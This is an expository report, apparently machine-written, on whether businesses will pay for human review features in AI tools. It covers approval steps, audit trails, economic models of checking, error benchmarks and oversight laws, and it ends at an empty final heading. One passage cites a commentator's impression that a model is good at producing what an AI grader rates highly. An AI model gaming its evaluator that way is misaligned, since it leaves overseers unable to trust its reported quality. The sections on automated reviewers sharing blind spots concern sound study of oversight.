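# Enterprise and professional demand for human review features in AI tools

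## Review features and the customers who might pay for them

A review feature is any part of an AI tool that helps a person approve, trace or check what the AI does. These features matter because companies now give AI tools work with real consequences, such as writing software, summarising contracts, drafting medical notes, settling small insurance claims and answering customers. A developer can let its tool run without interruption or build in points where a person steps in. Each of those points costs money to develop and may slow the user down, so whether it stays in a commercial product depends a good deal on whether anyone will pay for it.

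### Approval steps, audit trails and verification features

An approval step is a point at which the tool stops until a person agrees. For example, an AI accounts assistant might prepare a payment to a supplier, then wait for a clerk to approve it. In coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code, the approval step is a permission prompt shown before the agent runs a command or changes a file. Developers can often switch to an auto-approve mode, in which the agent acts without asking each time. In some products, a second AI system then reviews actions in the user's place and allows them, blocks them or refers them to a person. Many software teams also check code later through pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before anyone merges them.

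An audit trail is a stored record of who instructed the AI, what it did and who approved it. If a policyholder complains in June about a claim that an insurer's tool settled in March, the insurer can look up what happened.

A verification feature helps the user check an output. A common example is a contract summary in which each sentence links to the clause that supports it. A legal AI tool can also run the cases it cites through a citator, a database lawyers have long relied on to check whether a court decision exists and is still good law.

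A company can want one review feature and have no use for the others. An insurer may need records for handling complaints but be happy for the tool to close small claims without pausing for human review. A law firm may want source links in every memo but no approval steps, because a lawyer already has to send anything that leaves the firm.

The features also take very different amounts of the user's time. Software writes an audit trail in the background, so the user barely notices it, although the company has to store the records and keep them secure. A verification feature takes time only when someone uses it, and it saves time for a person who would have checked anyway, since following a link is quicker than searching an 80-page contract. An approval step delays work every time it appears. Pressure to make tools faster should therefore affect approval steps most. Proof that companies want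 audit trails is also weak evidence that they want approval steps.

### Vendors, buyers and users

The vendor is the company that sells the tool, the buyer is the organisation that pays for it, and the user is the person who works with it. In a one-lawyer practice, the buyer and the user are the same person, who can weigh the nuisance of a check directly against the risk of skipping it. Large organisations split the roles. A compliance department asks for the approval step, a purchasing department negotiates it, and a claims handler clicks through it. If the handler sees 50 requests a day and spends 20 seconds on each, the step takes about 17 minutes a day. The compliance department spends none of that time but gets most of the benefit, because it must explain a wrong payment to the board.

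A buyer in that position may order more approval steps than the work justifies, because the added effort looks negligible from a distance, and users may look for ways around them. Buying a review feature also doesn't ensure that users will review carefully. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many similar approval requests, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can each leave a company paying for a safeguard that catches very little.

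In other cases, users may want a review feature that the buyer does not. A hospital doctor who must sign an AI-drafted note, for example, may want links from the draft to the patient's record, while the purchasing office, comparing prices, sees no reason to pay extra for them.

Patients, policyholders and customers usually have no say in the purchase, though they suffer many of the errors. Their losses will not create demand for review features unless something makes the buyer or the user bear them.

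### Three possible sources of demand

Liability for errors is one way to pass the losses from a tool's mistakes back to the company that used it, through damages, a refund or a higher insurance premium. A company that expects to pay for errors has reason to want fewer of them, and also to want proof that it took care. Audit trails can supply that proof, but the other side's lawyers can ask for the same records, and a log showing that one employee approved 400 payments in an hour would help the claimant. Much also depends on how the contract divides the loss between buyer and vendor. If the buyer bears all of it, the vendor has a motive to build safeguards only as far as buyers insist on them.

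Professional accountability is a licensed professional's personal duty to answer for work they sign, whatever tool produced it. A lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases cannot blame the software, and the penalty may threaten the lawyer's licence as well as the firm's money. Because the user bears this risk personally, it should create demand mainly for verification features. An extra approval step adds little because the professional's signature already serves as approval.

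The remaining source of demand is rules, set by regulators or by customers' purchasing policies. Banks, for example, practise model risk management, which means they list, test, challenge and monitor the models they rely on. An AI tool that leaves no usable records is hard to fit into that process. Large customers can have a similar effect when they send suppliers questionnaires about AI, since a supplier may then buy a feature it would not otherwise have chosen. This demand can be steady, but it depends on how the rule is worded. If a rule requires only that a person be able to intervene, a stop button may satisfy it even if nobody uses it.

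### What review costs as the tools get faster

Against all three sources stands one plain pressure: review takes time, and buyers pay for AI to save time.

Some vendors charge extra for speed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the new models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text by which vendors bill). An optional fast mode produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. This shows what Anthropic thinks some customers will pay for speed, but not how many will pay it. OpenAI's pitch to businesses in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* likewise centres on getting more work done at lower cost.

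A pause for human review is also more noticeable when the tool is faster. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes for a task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75. Astra also scored higher. Waiting ten minutes for someone's approval would add 13% to Sol's time and 25% to Astra's.

The calculation is similar for money. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes the average cost per task across its main set of tests. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put that cost in October 2026 at $10.04 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and $6.25 for GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost, or less than a dollar. Ten minutes of review by an employee who costs $60 an hour comes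 to $10. As models get cheaper, the reviewer becomes the largest part of the cost, which managers looking for savings will notice.

### How often current models are wrong

Current error figures suggest that human reviewers are still needed, at least for work in which a wrong fact does damage, though better models might make them unnecessary.

The most direct figures come from a test called *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Each has one short, exact answer that only an expert would be likely to know, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The model gets no search tool or documents, and is told to answer only if confident and that declining is better than a wrong answer. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not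 attempted. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis.

The firm's headline measure of guessing is the "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct. A rate of 59% means that, of the questions the model failed to get right, it answered 59% wrongly and gave a partial answer or declined on the rest. The name makes it easy to mistake the rate for the share of all the model's answers that are false.

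In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In mid-November Artificial Analysis added GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. For three of these models the published rates and scores are enough to work out something closer to what a user would meet:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers |
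|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65 | about 17 | about 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets the most questions right, but about one in five of its definite answers is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon is wrong about one time in 25, but it gives no full answer to half the questions. A buyer worried about false statements could therefore choose a model that declines more often instead of paying for more checking, which may reduce demand for verification features.

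The figures change quickly, and sometimes they rise. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but two months later the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%. Over a longer period, models have improved greatly. The test also has a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The best net score that Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 was 4.8. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54, even though Artificial Analysis has removed the easier questions. Still, a company that relaxed its checks because one version did well could find the next version worse.

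These rates probably overstate how often professional products invent facts, because the test's questions are deliberately hard and most such products search a body of documents before answering. But models still make errors when they are given the source. GDP.pdf sets 100 tasks on long professional documents totaling 4,592 pages. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion in 33.2% of the tasks. Meeting every criterion is hard because the tasks average about 13 each, and a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, would still pass only about a third of the tasks. Work of this quality is awkward to review because nearly everything is right, but about two in three responses need a correction and the reviewer does not know where to look.

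The best score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, was 88.56% at the start of October, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. At that score, a model gets roughly one task in nine wrong. The top three models, from two vendors, scored within 0.3 percentage points of one another, so changing supplier would not have helped much. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, already accepts a stricter standard than average accuracy. It helped Artificial Analysis build a test in which a legal document scores zero if it contains a single material hallucination, even if it satisfies every other criterion. Harvey presumably expects its customers to care about the result.

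No single review feature would catch all of these errors. A source link exposes a claim that the source does not support, but it does not show what the summary left out. Artificial Analysis found GPT-6.2 Sol more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts when answering questions in one of its coding tests. Fact tests also miss cases in which the model does good work on the wrong task. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. An approval step before the work begins would be the natural remedy. Mowshowitz adds that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's impression, but if it is right, it is a reason not to leave the approval to an automated reviewer.

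### What would count as demand

Companies may need to check AI output without being willing to pay for features that help them do it. Evidence of a market comes from what buyers say, what they write into contracts and what users do, and these can conflict within a single company. For example, the head of technology might tell a pollster that human oversight is essential, and the contract might require an approval step for every change to live systems, while developers facing a deadline switch on auto-approve mode.

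An answer to a pollster is the weakest of these as evidence, because the respondent gives up nothing by answering. A contract term counts for more, since the buyer gave up bargaining power or money to get it, although lawyers also copy clauses from one agreement to the next without much thought. Observed behaviour shows what people do when a check takes up their time, but the user and the buyer may be different people. A developer who turns off permission prompts shows how patient the developer is, not what the employer would pay to keep them on. Default settings also make behaviour harder to interpret, since plenty of people never change them.

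Vendors have reason to respond to whatever affects sales and renewals. The questions are whether business demand for review features affects them, which features it covers, and whether it is strong enough to change what vendors build.

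## Economic theory of when a firm pays for checking

A firm that cares only about money will pay for a check when the losses it expects to avoid exceed the cost of checking. For a single piece of AI output, the condition is

p × d × s × L > c

where p is the chance that the output contains a serious error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss if nobody does, s is the share of that loss the firm bears, and c is the cost of the review.

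Suppose an AI tool drafts supply contracts, and 2% of the drafts contain an error that would cost $50,000. The reviewer catches 60% of these errors, and the firm bears the whole loss. Review is then worth 0.02 × 0.6 × 1 × $50,000, or $600 per contract. If it takes half an hour of a lawyer's time at $160 an hour, the firm spends $80 to save $600. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

| Case | p | d | s | Value of review per contract | Worth $80? |
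|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 0.6 | 1 | $600 | Yes |
| Inattentive reviewer | 2% | 0.1 | 1 | $100 | Barely |
| Firm bears a tenth of the loss | 2% | 0.6 | 0.1 | $60 | No |
| More accurate AI | 0.1% | 0.6 | 1 | $30 | No |

If a clerk could do the same check for $10, it would pay in all four cases.

The more accurate the AI, the more an error must cost for review to be worth paying for. With an error rate of 2%, an $80 review is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $6,700. At 0.1%, the threshold is about $133,000.

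People act on the error rate they believe an AI has, which may differ from the true rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited time among projects. Workers who overrate the AI reduce their own effort too fast, so over some range a larger model worsens the joint result. Workers who underrate it still benefit from better models, but more slowly. A vendor that oversells its tool's accuracy could therefore reduce demand for review even where review would be worth its cost.

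### When someone else bears the loss

The share s is often below one, because the person harmed may never trace the error to the tool, and liability caps and insurance can also shift the cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) bases its account of the market for checking on a similar quantity, the "priced liability wedge", which is the degree to which unchecked risk affects the firm's own profits through lawsuits, insurance requirements, disclosure rules or reputational damage.

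In their model, a firm sets a verification budget B and checks a task only if checking costs less than B. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses B to minimise

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − v(B)) × N

A firm's checking budget is best when the last dollar spent on checking cuts its expected liability by one dollar. The firm spends C(B) on checking, which lets it verify a share v(B) of the work its AI agents do. N is the total amount of that work, τ measures how closely it matches what people intended, and ℓ is the liability wedge.

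The budget rises with ℓ, and also with N, because a firm that runs more agents has more exposure. It falls as the agents become more reliable. If ℓ is zero, the second term disappears and the firm gains nothing by spending on checking. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect budgets to shrink to the minimum when nobody pays for unverified failures. They expect firms to hire expert reviewers in fields such as healthcare, finance and defence, where firms pay for failures, and to do without them where harm is spread thinly or enforcement is weak. Work whose errors take years to surface, such as advice on corporate strategy, would mostly go unchecked, since checking it means paying an expert to answer for the eventual outcome.

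Two further problems hold down spending on checking. One firm's checking produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other firms use for free. Buyers also struggle to tell carefully checked work from unchecked work, so unchecked work, which is cheaper, can drive checked work out of the market.

Catalini and colleagues present this part of their paper as a sketch, with a full formal treatment to follow, and they do not estimate ℓ for any industry. Few would dispute that firms take more care when they pay for mistakes, but how low ℓ is in practice remains an open question. A wedge of exactly zero must be rare among companies that have regular customers to lose.

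A similar gap exists inside the firm. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. Its formula for the net gain from checking is close to the rule above: the AI's error rate, times the chance of spotting an error, times the gain from correcting it, minus the cost of checking. The gain from correcting an error is less than the full loss the error would cause, because the worker has to redo the task and may get it wrong too.

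Whether a check is worthwhile depends on whose gain is counted. In the paper's illustrative example, success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. A rational worker will therefore skip some checks that the employer would want, even without laziness or automation bias. The drop in checking can also be abrupt. Two workers with almost the same skill at checking may settle into quite different ways of working, so review in a department could collapse without much warning as the tools improve.

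### Paying reviewers to stay alert

An employer can see that a reviewer clicked "approve" but not how carefully the reviewer checked. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found in 2025 that paying for results makes careful review expensive when the AI is nearly always right. A reviewer who does nothing then gets nearly the same results as one who works hard, so the pay needed to make hard work worthwhile rises steeply. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, a rational firm may respond by delaying adoption, relying on the AI alone and accepting some failures, or even choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

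Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the result. The AI errs with probability p, and a reviewer who makes an effort e catches an error with probability q(e). The finished work is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it, so its accuracy is

1 − p(1 − q(e))

Effort can raise accuracy by at most p, so a bonus based on accuracy has almost nothing to reward as p approaches zero.

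In the contract example, suppose careful reading takes the lawyer $10 worth of extra effort per contract and catches 60% of errors, while skimming catches none. The firm pays a bonus for each contract that turns out to be correct. With an error rate of 2%, careful reading raises the chance of earning the bonus by 1.2 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $833 to justify the effort. The firm would pay it on more than 99% of contracts, for review worth $600 per contract. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bonus would have to be about $16,700, for review worth $30.

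Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme that pays in proportion to correct work, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate. Spot checks on a random sample of ordinary work face the same minimum, because errors are as rare in the sample as in the rest. Under more elaborate schemes, the required payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer, but the proven minimum grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p if the reviewer is risk-neutral. As the error rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, the first minimum rises twentyfold and the second less than twofold. The paradox is therefore unavoidable as the error rate approaches zero, but its cost to a firm at today's error rates depends on the payment scheme.

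The proofs also assume that pay cannot fall below zero, which rules out fines. In the example, a fine of $833 for each missed error would give the lawyer the same incentive to stay attentive, and a careful lawyer would pay an average of only $6.67 per contract. At the lower error rate, the fine would have to rise to about $16,700, but the average would still be $6.67 because the lawyer would be fined less often. Professional accountability works somewhat like a fine, so it may sustain review where a bonus would be prohibitively expensive. Knowledge at Wharton, however, warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

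Willing reviewers may also lose the skill they need. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives the smallest share of cases that people must handle themselves to keep their skill constant as γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, γ is how fast skill fades and φ is how fast people learn from failures. If φ is ten times γ, the share is 83% at a failure rate of 2% and 99% at 0.1%. For radiology, the paper's estimate is more than nine cases in ten, and no hospital would buy an AI tool on those terms. The numbers depend heavily on the assumption that people learn mainly from the AI's failures. The less people learn from checking a correct answer, the stronger the effect, and it disappears only if they learn as much from such a check as from diagnosing a failure.

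### Reviewers who absorb blame

So far the reviewer has been useful only for catching errors. A firm might also value having someone to blame.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people with little control over an automated system end up with the responsibility when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the nearest human operator protects the system and its designers by absorbing the blame. One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Other readings misled the operators, who shut off the emergency pumps. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but newspapers blamed "human error" and paid much less attention to the control room's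 design or to managers who had put off repairs.

Psychological experiments give the idea some support. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, with no indication of which team member had caused it. They assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, to a person teamed with an AI than to a person teamed with another human, apparently because they saw the AI as having less freedom to act. This held even when participants imagined themselves as that person. All four studies used imagined bank loans and measured how participants assigned blame, so they don't show how a court would divide damages.

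Elish writes about accidents and does not claim that companies buy oversight for this purpose. If they did, the rule would need another term. Suppose a named reviewer cuts the firm's share of any loss from 100% to 70%. With an error rate of 2% and a loss of $50,000 per error, a reviewer who catches nothing is still worth $300 per contract. Such a firm would want an approval step that records the reviewer's name, and would have little use for features that help the reviewer catch errors.

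Employers are usually legally liable for their employees' mistakes, so blaming the employee who approved an AI output protects a firm's reputation more than its finances. An AI vendor can shift blame more easily because the person approving the output works for its customer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful drug and a nurse who is blamed for not catching it, while the provider disclaims responsibility. A vendor in that position has a reason to keep an approval step even if no customer has asked for it. Review features kept for this reason would be easy to dismiss and would do little to help the person reviewing the output.

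### Penalties as proof of real oversight

A client who pays extra for human oversight can't easily tell whether it happened, since AI-drafted advice looks the same whether or not a competent person oversaw it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) examines one solution, in which the provider promises to pay a penalty if the work fails. If the penalty is large enough, only a provider with real oversight can afford to make the promise.

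Not every failure can be proved, so the penalty has to exceed the loss. For a $50,000 engagement and an 85% chance of proving a failure, the penalty must be at least $58,800. If the tool that does the work and the tool that checks it share an underlying model, both will miss some of the same errors, and failures become harder to prove. If this reduces the chance of proof by a third, the minimum penalty rises to about $88,000.

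Courts in many countries refuse to enforce penalties far above the actual loss. English courts allow higher penalties if these protect a legitimate interest, and Bauer asks what would happen if the courts treated the upkeep of human oversight as one. The answer is circular, because courts would recognise the interest only if clients were actually buying oversight, and clients can buy it with confidence only if courts enforce the penalties. In Bauer's calibration for England, the market settles either at plain compensation, where promises of oversight prove nothing, or at penalties of up to four times the loss. If insurers withdraw enough cover for long enough, the market can move from the higher penalties to plain compensation and stay there after the cover returns.

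Bauer knows of no court that has recognised this interest, and took the model's inputs from legal sources and an earlier paper rather than estimating them from contract data. Bauer also discloses running a compliance advisory firm. The trap may not be expensive in any case, because parties can restate the promise as a primary obligation, which the penalty rule does not apply to. For the market in review features, it is more useful to know that a buyer may pay for a promise about oversight without specifying any feature, leaving the provider to work out how to keep it.

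### Cheaper checks, planted errors and automated reviewers

Most of these problems ease if checking becomes cheaper. If the lawyer's half hour fell to three minutes, perhaps with a link from each clause to the negotiated terms, the cost would fall from $80 to $8, and review would be worth its cost in every row of the table. Cachon likewise argued at a Wharton event that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results (summarised in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*). In Huang and colleagues' model, however, some workers who become better at checking respond by giving the AI more of the work than their employer would like, and quality falls.

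Firms can also review only the items most likely to contain errors. If 10% of the contracts contain 80% of the errors, and the tool can identify those contracts, the error rate in that group is 16% and review is worth $4,800 per contract. For the rest it is worth about $130. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that the best policy in the setting it studied was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give the uncertain ones to people. Also showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing. This finding supports demand for tools that refer uncertain cases to a person, and weakens the case for requiring approval of every item. Such referral depends on the AI's confidence being a reliable guide to its accuracy, and the AA-Omniscience results show how much models differ in this.

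Yin and colleagues propose that firms keep reviewers attentive by planting errors in a small share of the AI's output and paying a bonus to reviewers who find them. In the contract example, planting errors in 5% of drafts and paying $333 for each one found would give the lawyer enough reason to review the drafts attentively. The bonus would cost an average of $10 per contract, whatever the AI's real error rate. The firm would also have to create convincing errors and remove any that reviewers missed before the contracts went out.

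Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data, where it cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by 70% to 80%. The tests assume that reviewers respond to money exactly as the model predicts, so they do not show how a tired claims handler would behave. The scheme would create demand for an unusual review feature that tests the reviewer.

Automated review could eliminate the cost of human attention. A second AI system might check a contract for a few cents, making it worthwhile to check almost everything. But two systems trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because measured checking increases while shared errors go undetected.

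Suppose an automated reviewer catches 90% of errors in testing. In real use, half of the errors are ones that both the reviewer and the system it checks are prone to, and the reviewer catches none of those. It therefore catches 45% overall, and 1.1% of contracts still contain an error. If human reviewers catch 60% of the remaining errors, human review is worth $330 per contract. A firm that trusted the test result would estimate a remaining error rate of 0.2%, value human review at $60 per contract, and stop paying the $80 it costs. Shared blind spots can lead firms to drop human review where it is still needed. Checks that do not rely on a model's judgement, such as looking up a case in a citator, largely avoid this problem.

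### Predictions to test against the evidence

If this reasoning is right, buyers should want audit trails more than approval steps, because an audit trail costs so little per item that it can be worth buying even when errors are rare. Their contracts should therefore require logs of nearly all actions, and approval only for a short list of costly or irreversible ones. If buyers insisted on approval for routine actions when no regulator required it, that would be evidence against the theory.

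The theory predicts that users will approve more quickly, or switch approval steps off, as they gain experience with a tool that seldom fails, especially if their employer bears the loss. Licensed professionals should keep using verification features longer because they bear some of the loss themselves. If they neglect checks as often as other users, personal liability is a weaker motive than the theory assumes. Demand for review features should also rise after a court or regulator makes firms pay for a type of error, even if the AI's error rate has not changed.

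Firms that want errors caught will be hard to distinguish from firms that want someone to blame, since both may buy the same approval step. They should differ, however, in their attitude to tools that plant errors to measure how many reviewers miss. A firm that wants errors caught has good reason to pay for such a tool, while a firm that wants someone to blame would rather not have a record of what its reviewers miss.

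## Laws that require human oversight

A law can lead a company to buy a review feature it would not otherwise buy. Some laws require vendors to build such features and buyers to appoint people to use them. Others give companies a legal advantage if a person makes the final decision. Purchases made to avoid a penalty bring vendors the same revenue as voluntary ones, but they are poor evidence of what buyers would choose freely.

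### Design, logs and overseers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes oversight duties only on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, judging whether people can repay a loan and pricing health insurance. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as lifts and medical devices. Coding agents, contract-drafting tools and ordinary customer-service chatbots usually fall outside both lists, so the Act creates little demand for review features in them.

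The European Commission's *Article 14* requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The vendor can build the necessary measures into the product or specify measures for the buyer to put in place.

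Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output, except when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in a crowd. In that case, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the buyer acts on it. EU or national law can lift that requirement for police and border authorities.

High-risk systems must also automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. Only remote biometric systems must record who checked the result, so a hiring tool's log could show that the software ranked an applicant 40th without showing whether anyone read the application.

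Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the buyer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. The vendor has the same duty for logs it controls, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Once these duties apply, a breach could cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

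### From a legal duty to a product function

In a hiring tool, the duties might lead to the following functions:

| Duty | Who carries it | Possible function |
|---|---|---|
| Let people reverse an output | Vendor | A button that returns a rejected applicant to the pool |
| Let people stop the system | Vendor | A control that pauses all screening |
| Record events automatically | Vendor | A log of each ranking and the software version behind it |
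| Keep logs for at least six months | Vendor and buyer, each for the logs they control | Storage and export |
| Assign competent overseers | Buyer | A setting that names a reviewer for each vacancy |

An override button follows quite directly from Article 14 of the EU AI Act. If a recruiter uses it to restore an applicant whom the tool rejected, Article 12 does not clearly require the log to include the recruiter's name or reason. The buyer could also use a memo, rather than software, to appoint the recruiter to oversee the tool.

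Legal advisers recommend more than this minimum. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides so that patterns of disagreement can lead to improvements. According to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an organisation chart does not prove oversight, and companies should document the named reviewer, that person's authority, what triggers an intervention and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

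*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work. It proposes also recording each oversight checkpoint and who was responsible for the final decision. Courts have not yet ruled on this reading because the duty does not yet apply. Much of the demand for detailed audit trails may therefore come from cautious interpretations of the Act, which a later court ruling or technical standard could weaken.

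It is harder to show that a law caused a vendor to add a function. ServisBOT, which sells customer-service chatbots, discusses Article 14 of the EU AI Act in its marketing, so it evidently sees the law as a selling point. But it also says that human involvement has been normal in service centres for years, which suggests that the practice came before the law. A function that a vendor released only in the EU, or just before a deadline, would be better evidence.

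### Adding a person to avoid a rule

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

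Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a lender's software rejects an online application by itself. If a loan officer reads the file, treats the software's score as one consideration and makes the decision, only the rest of the GDPR applies. An approval step can therefore free the lender from Article 22's conditions, even if the loan officer never catches an error.

EU data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be meaningful, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A lender in that position needs evidence that its staff sometimes reach a different conclusion, or at least look at something besides the score, because a click on "approve"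 is not enough.

California's new privacy rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, have a similar limit. They cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a tool falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

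A business that does not meet the test must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn it. Handling appeals may be much cheaper than reviewing every decision. Suppose a lender handles 1,000 applications a month. Reviewing each one for ten minutes, at $60 an hour, would cost $10,000. If 30 applicants appeal and each appeal takes an hour, the cost is $1,800. The lender would also have to send notices and answer requests for information, but many businesses could still find it cheaper to follow the rules than to avoid them by reviewing every decision. Those businesses would want a good system for handling appeals and would have little use for an approval step on every decision.

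### Review after a refusal in Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state later moved the date to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The governor signed a narrower replacement in May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

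The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that makes, guides or assists decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, insurance or healthcare, if its output materially influences the result. Adding a person to the process does not automatically exempt a tool. The law excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review and produce no score or recommendation that influences the outcome, so a vendor could avoid it by removing the score and keeping the summary.

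A person who receives an adverse decision can request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. But the company owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a business with thin margins may argue that it cannot afford the review. The vendor must supply instructions for human review but does not have to build any particular feature. The company and the vendor must both keep records of their compliance for at least three years.

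Colorado's law also limits enforcement. Until 2030, the state attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if correction is possible, before taking action. *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), the legislature's summary, adds that the law creates no new right for individuals to sue. A company might reasonably wait for a warning before buying human review features. However, Holland & Knight (2026) report that the law voids contract clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of the technology, so a buyer cannot pass that risk to the vendor.

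The attorney general's rules were still in draft in late October. Under the draft, a tool's output is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if the reviewer saw the output and reached the same conclusion. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this would catch reviewers who reached the same answer independently and would weaken the incentive to review at all. The criticism is fair if the presumption is taken alone, but the draft lets companies rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, which would make a record of what the reviewer read quite valuable.

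Crenshaw also argued that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override, but the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output. The Chamber evidently wants human review to count in a company's favour but does not want the state to specify it in detail. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

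### Reserving medical refusals for clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, comes closest to requiring an approval step. Health insurers may use AI when reviewing treatment requests, but the AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That decision must be made by a licensed physician or another licensed clinician competent in the relevant field. Colorado's legislature passed a bill on human review of AI insurance decisions in 2026, but the governor had not yet signed it when the Kiowa County Press reported on it.

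An insurer could still have a doctor sign every refusal without using much medical judgement. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used an automated system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. The system was a simple matching program, and the denials came before SB 1120.

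### Whether oversight mandates do harm

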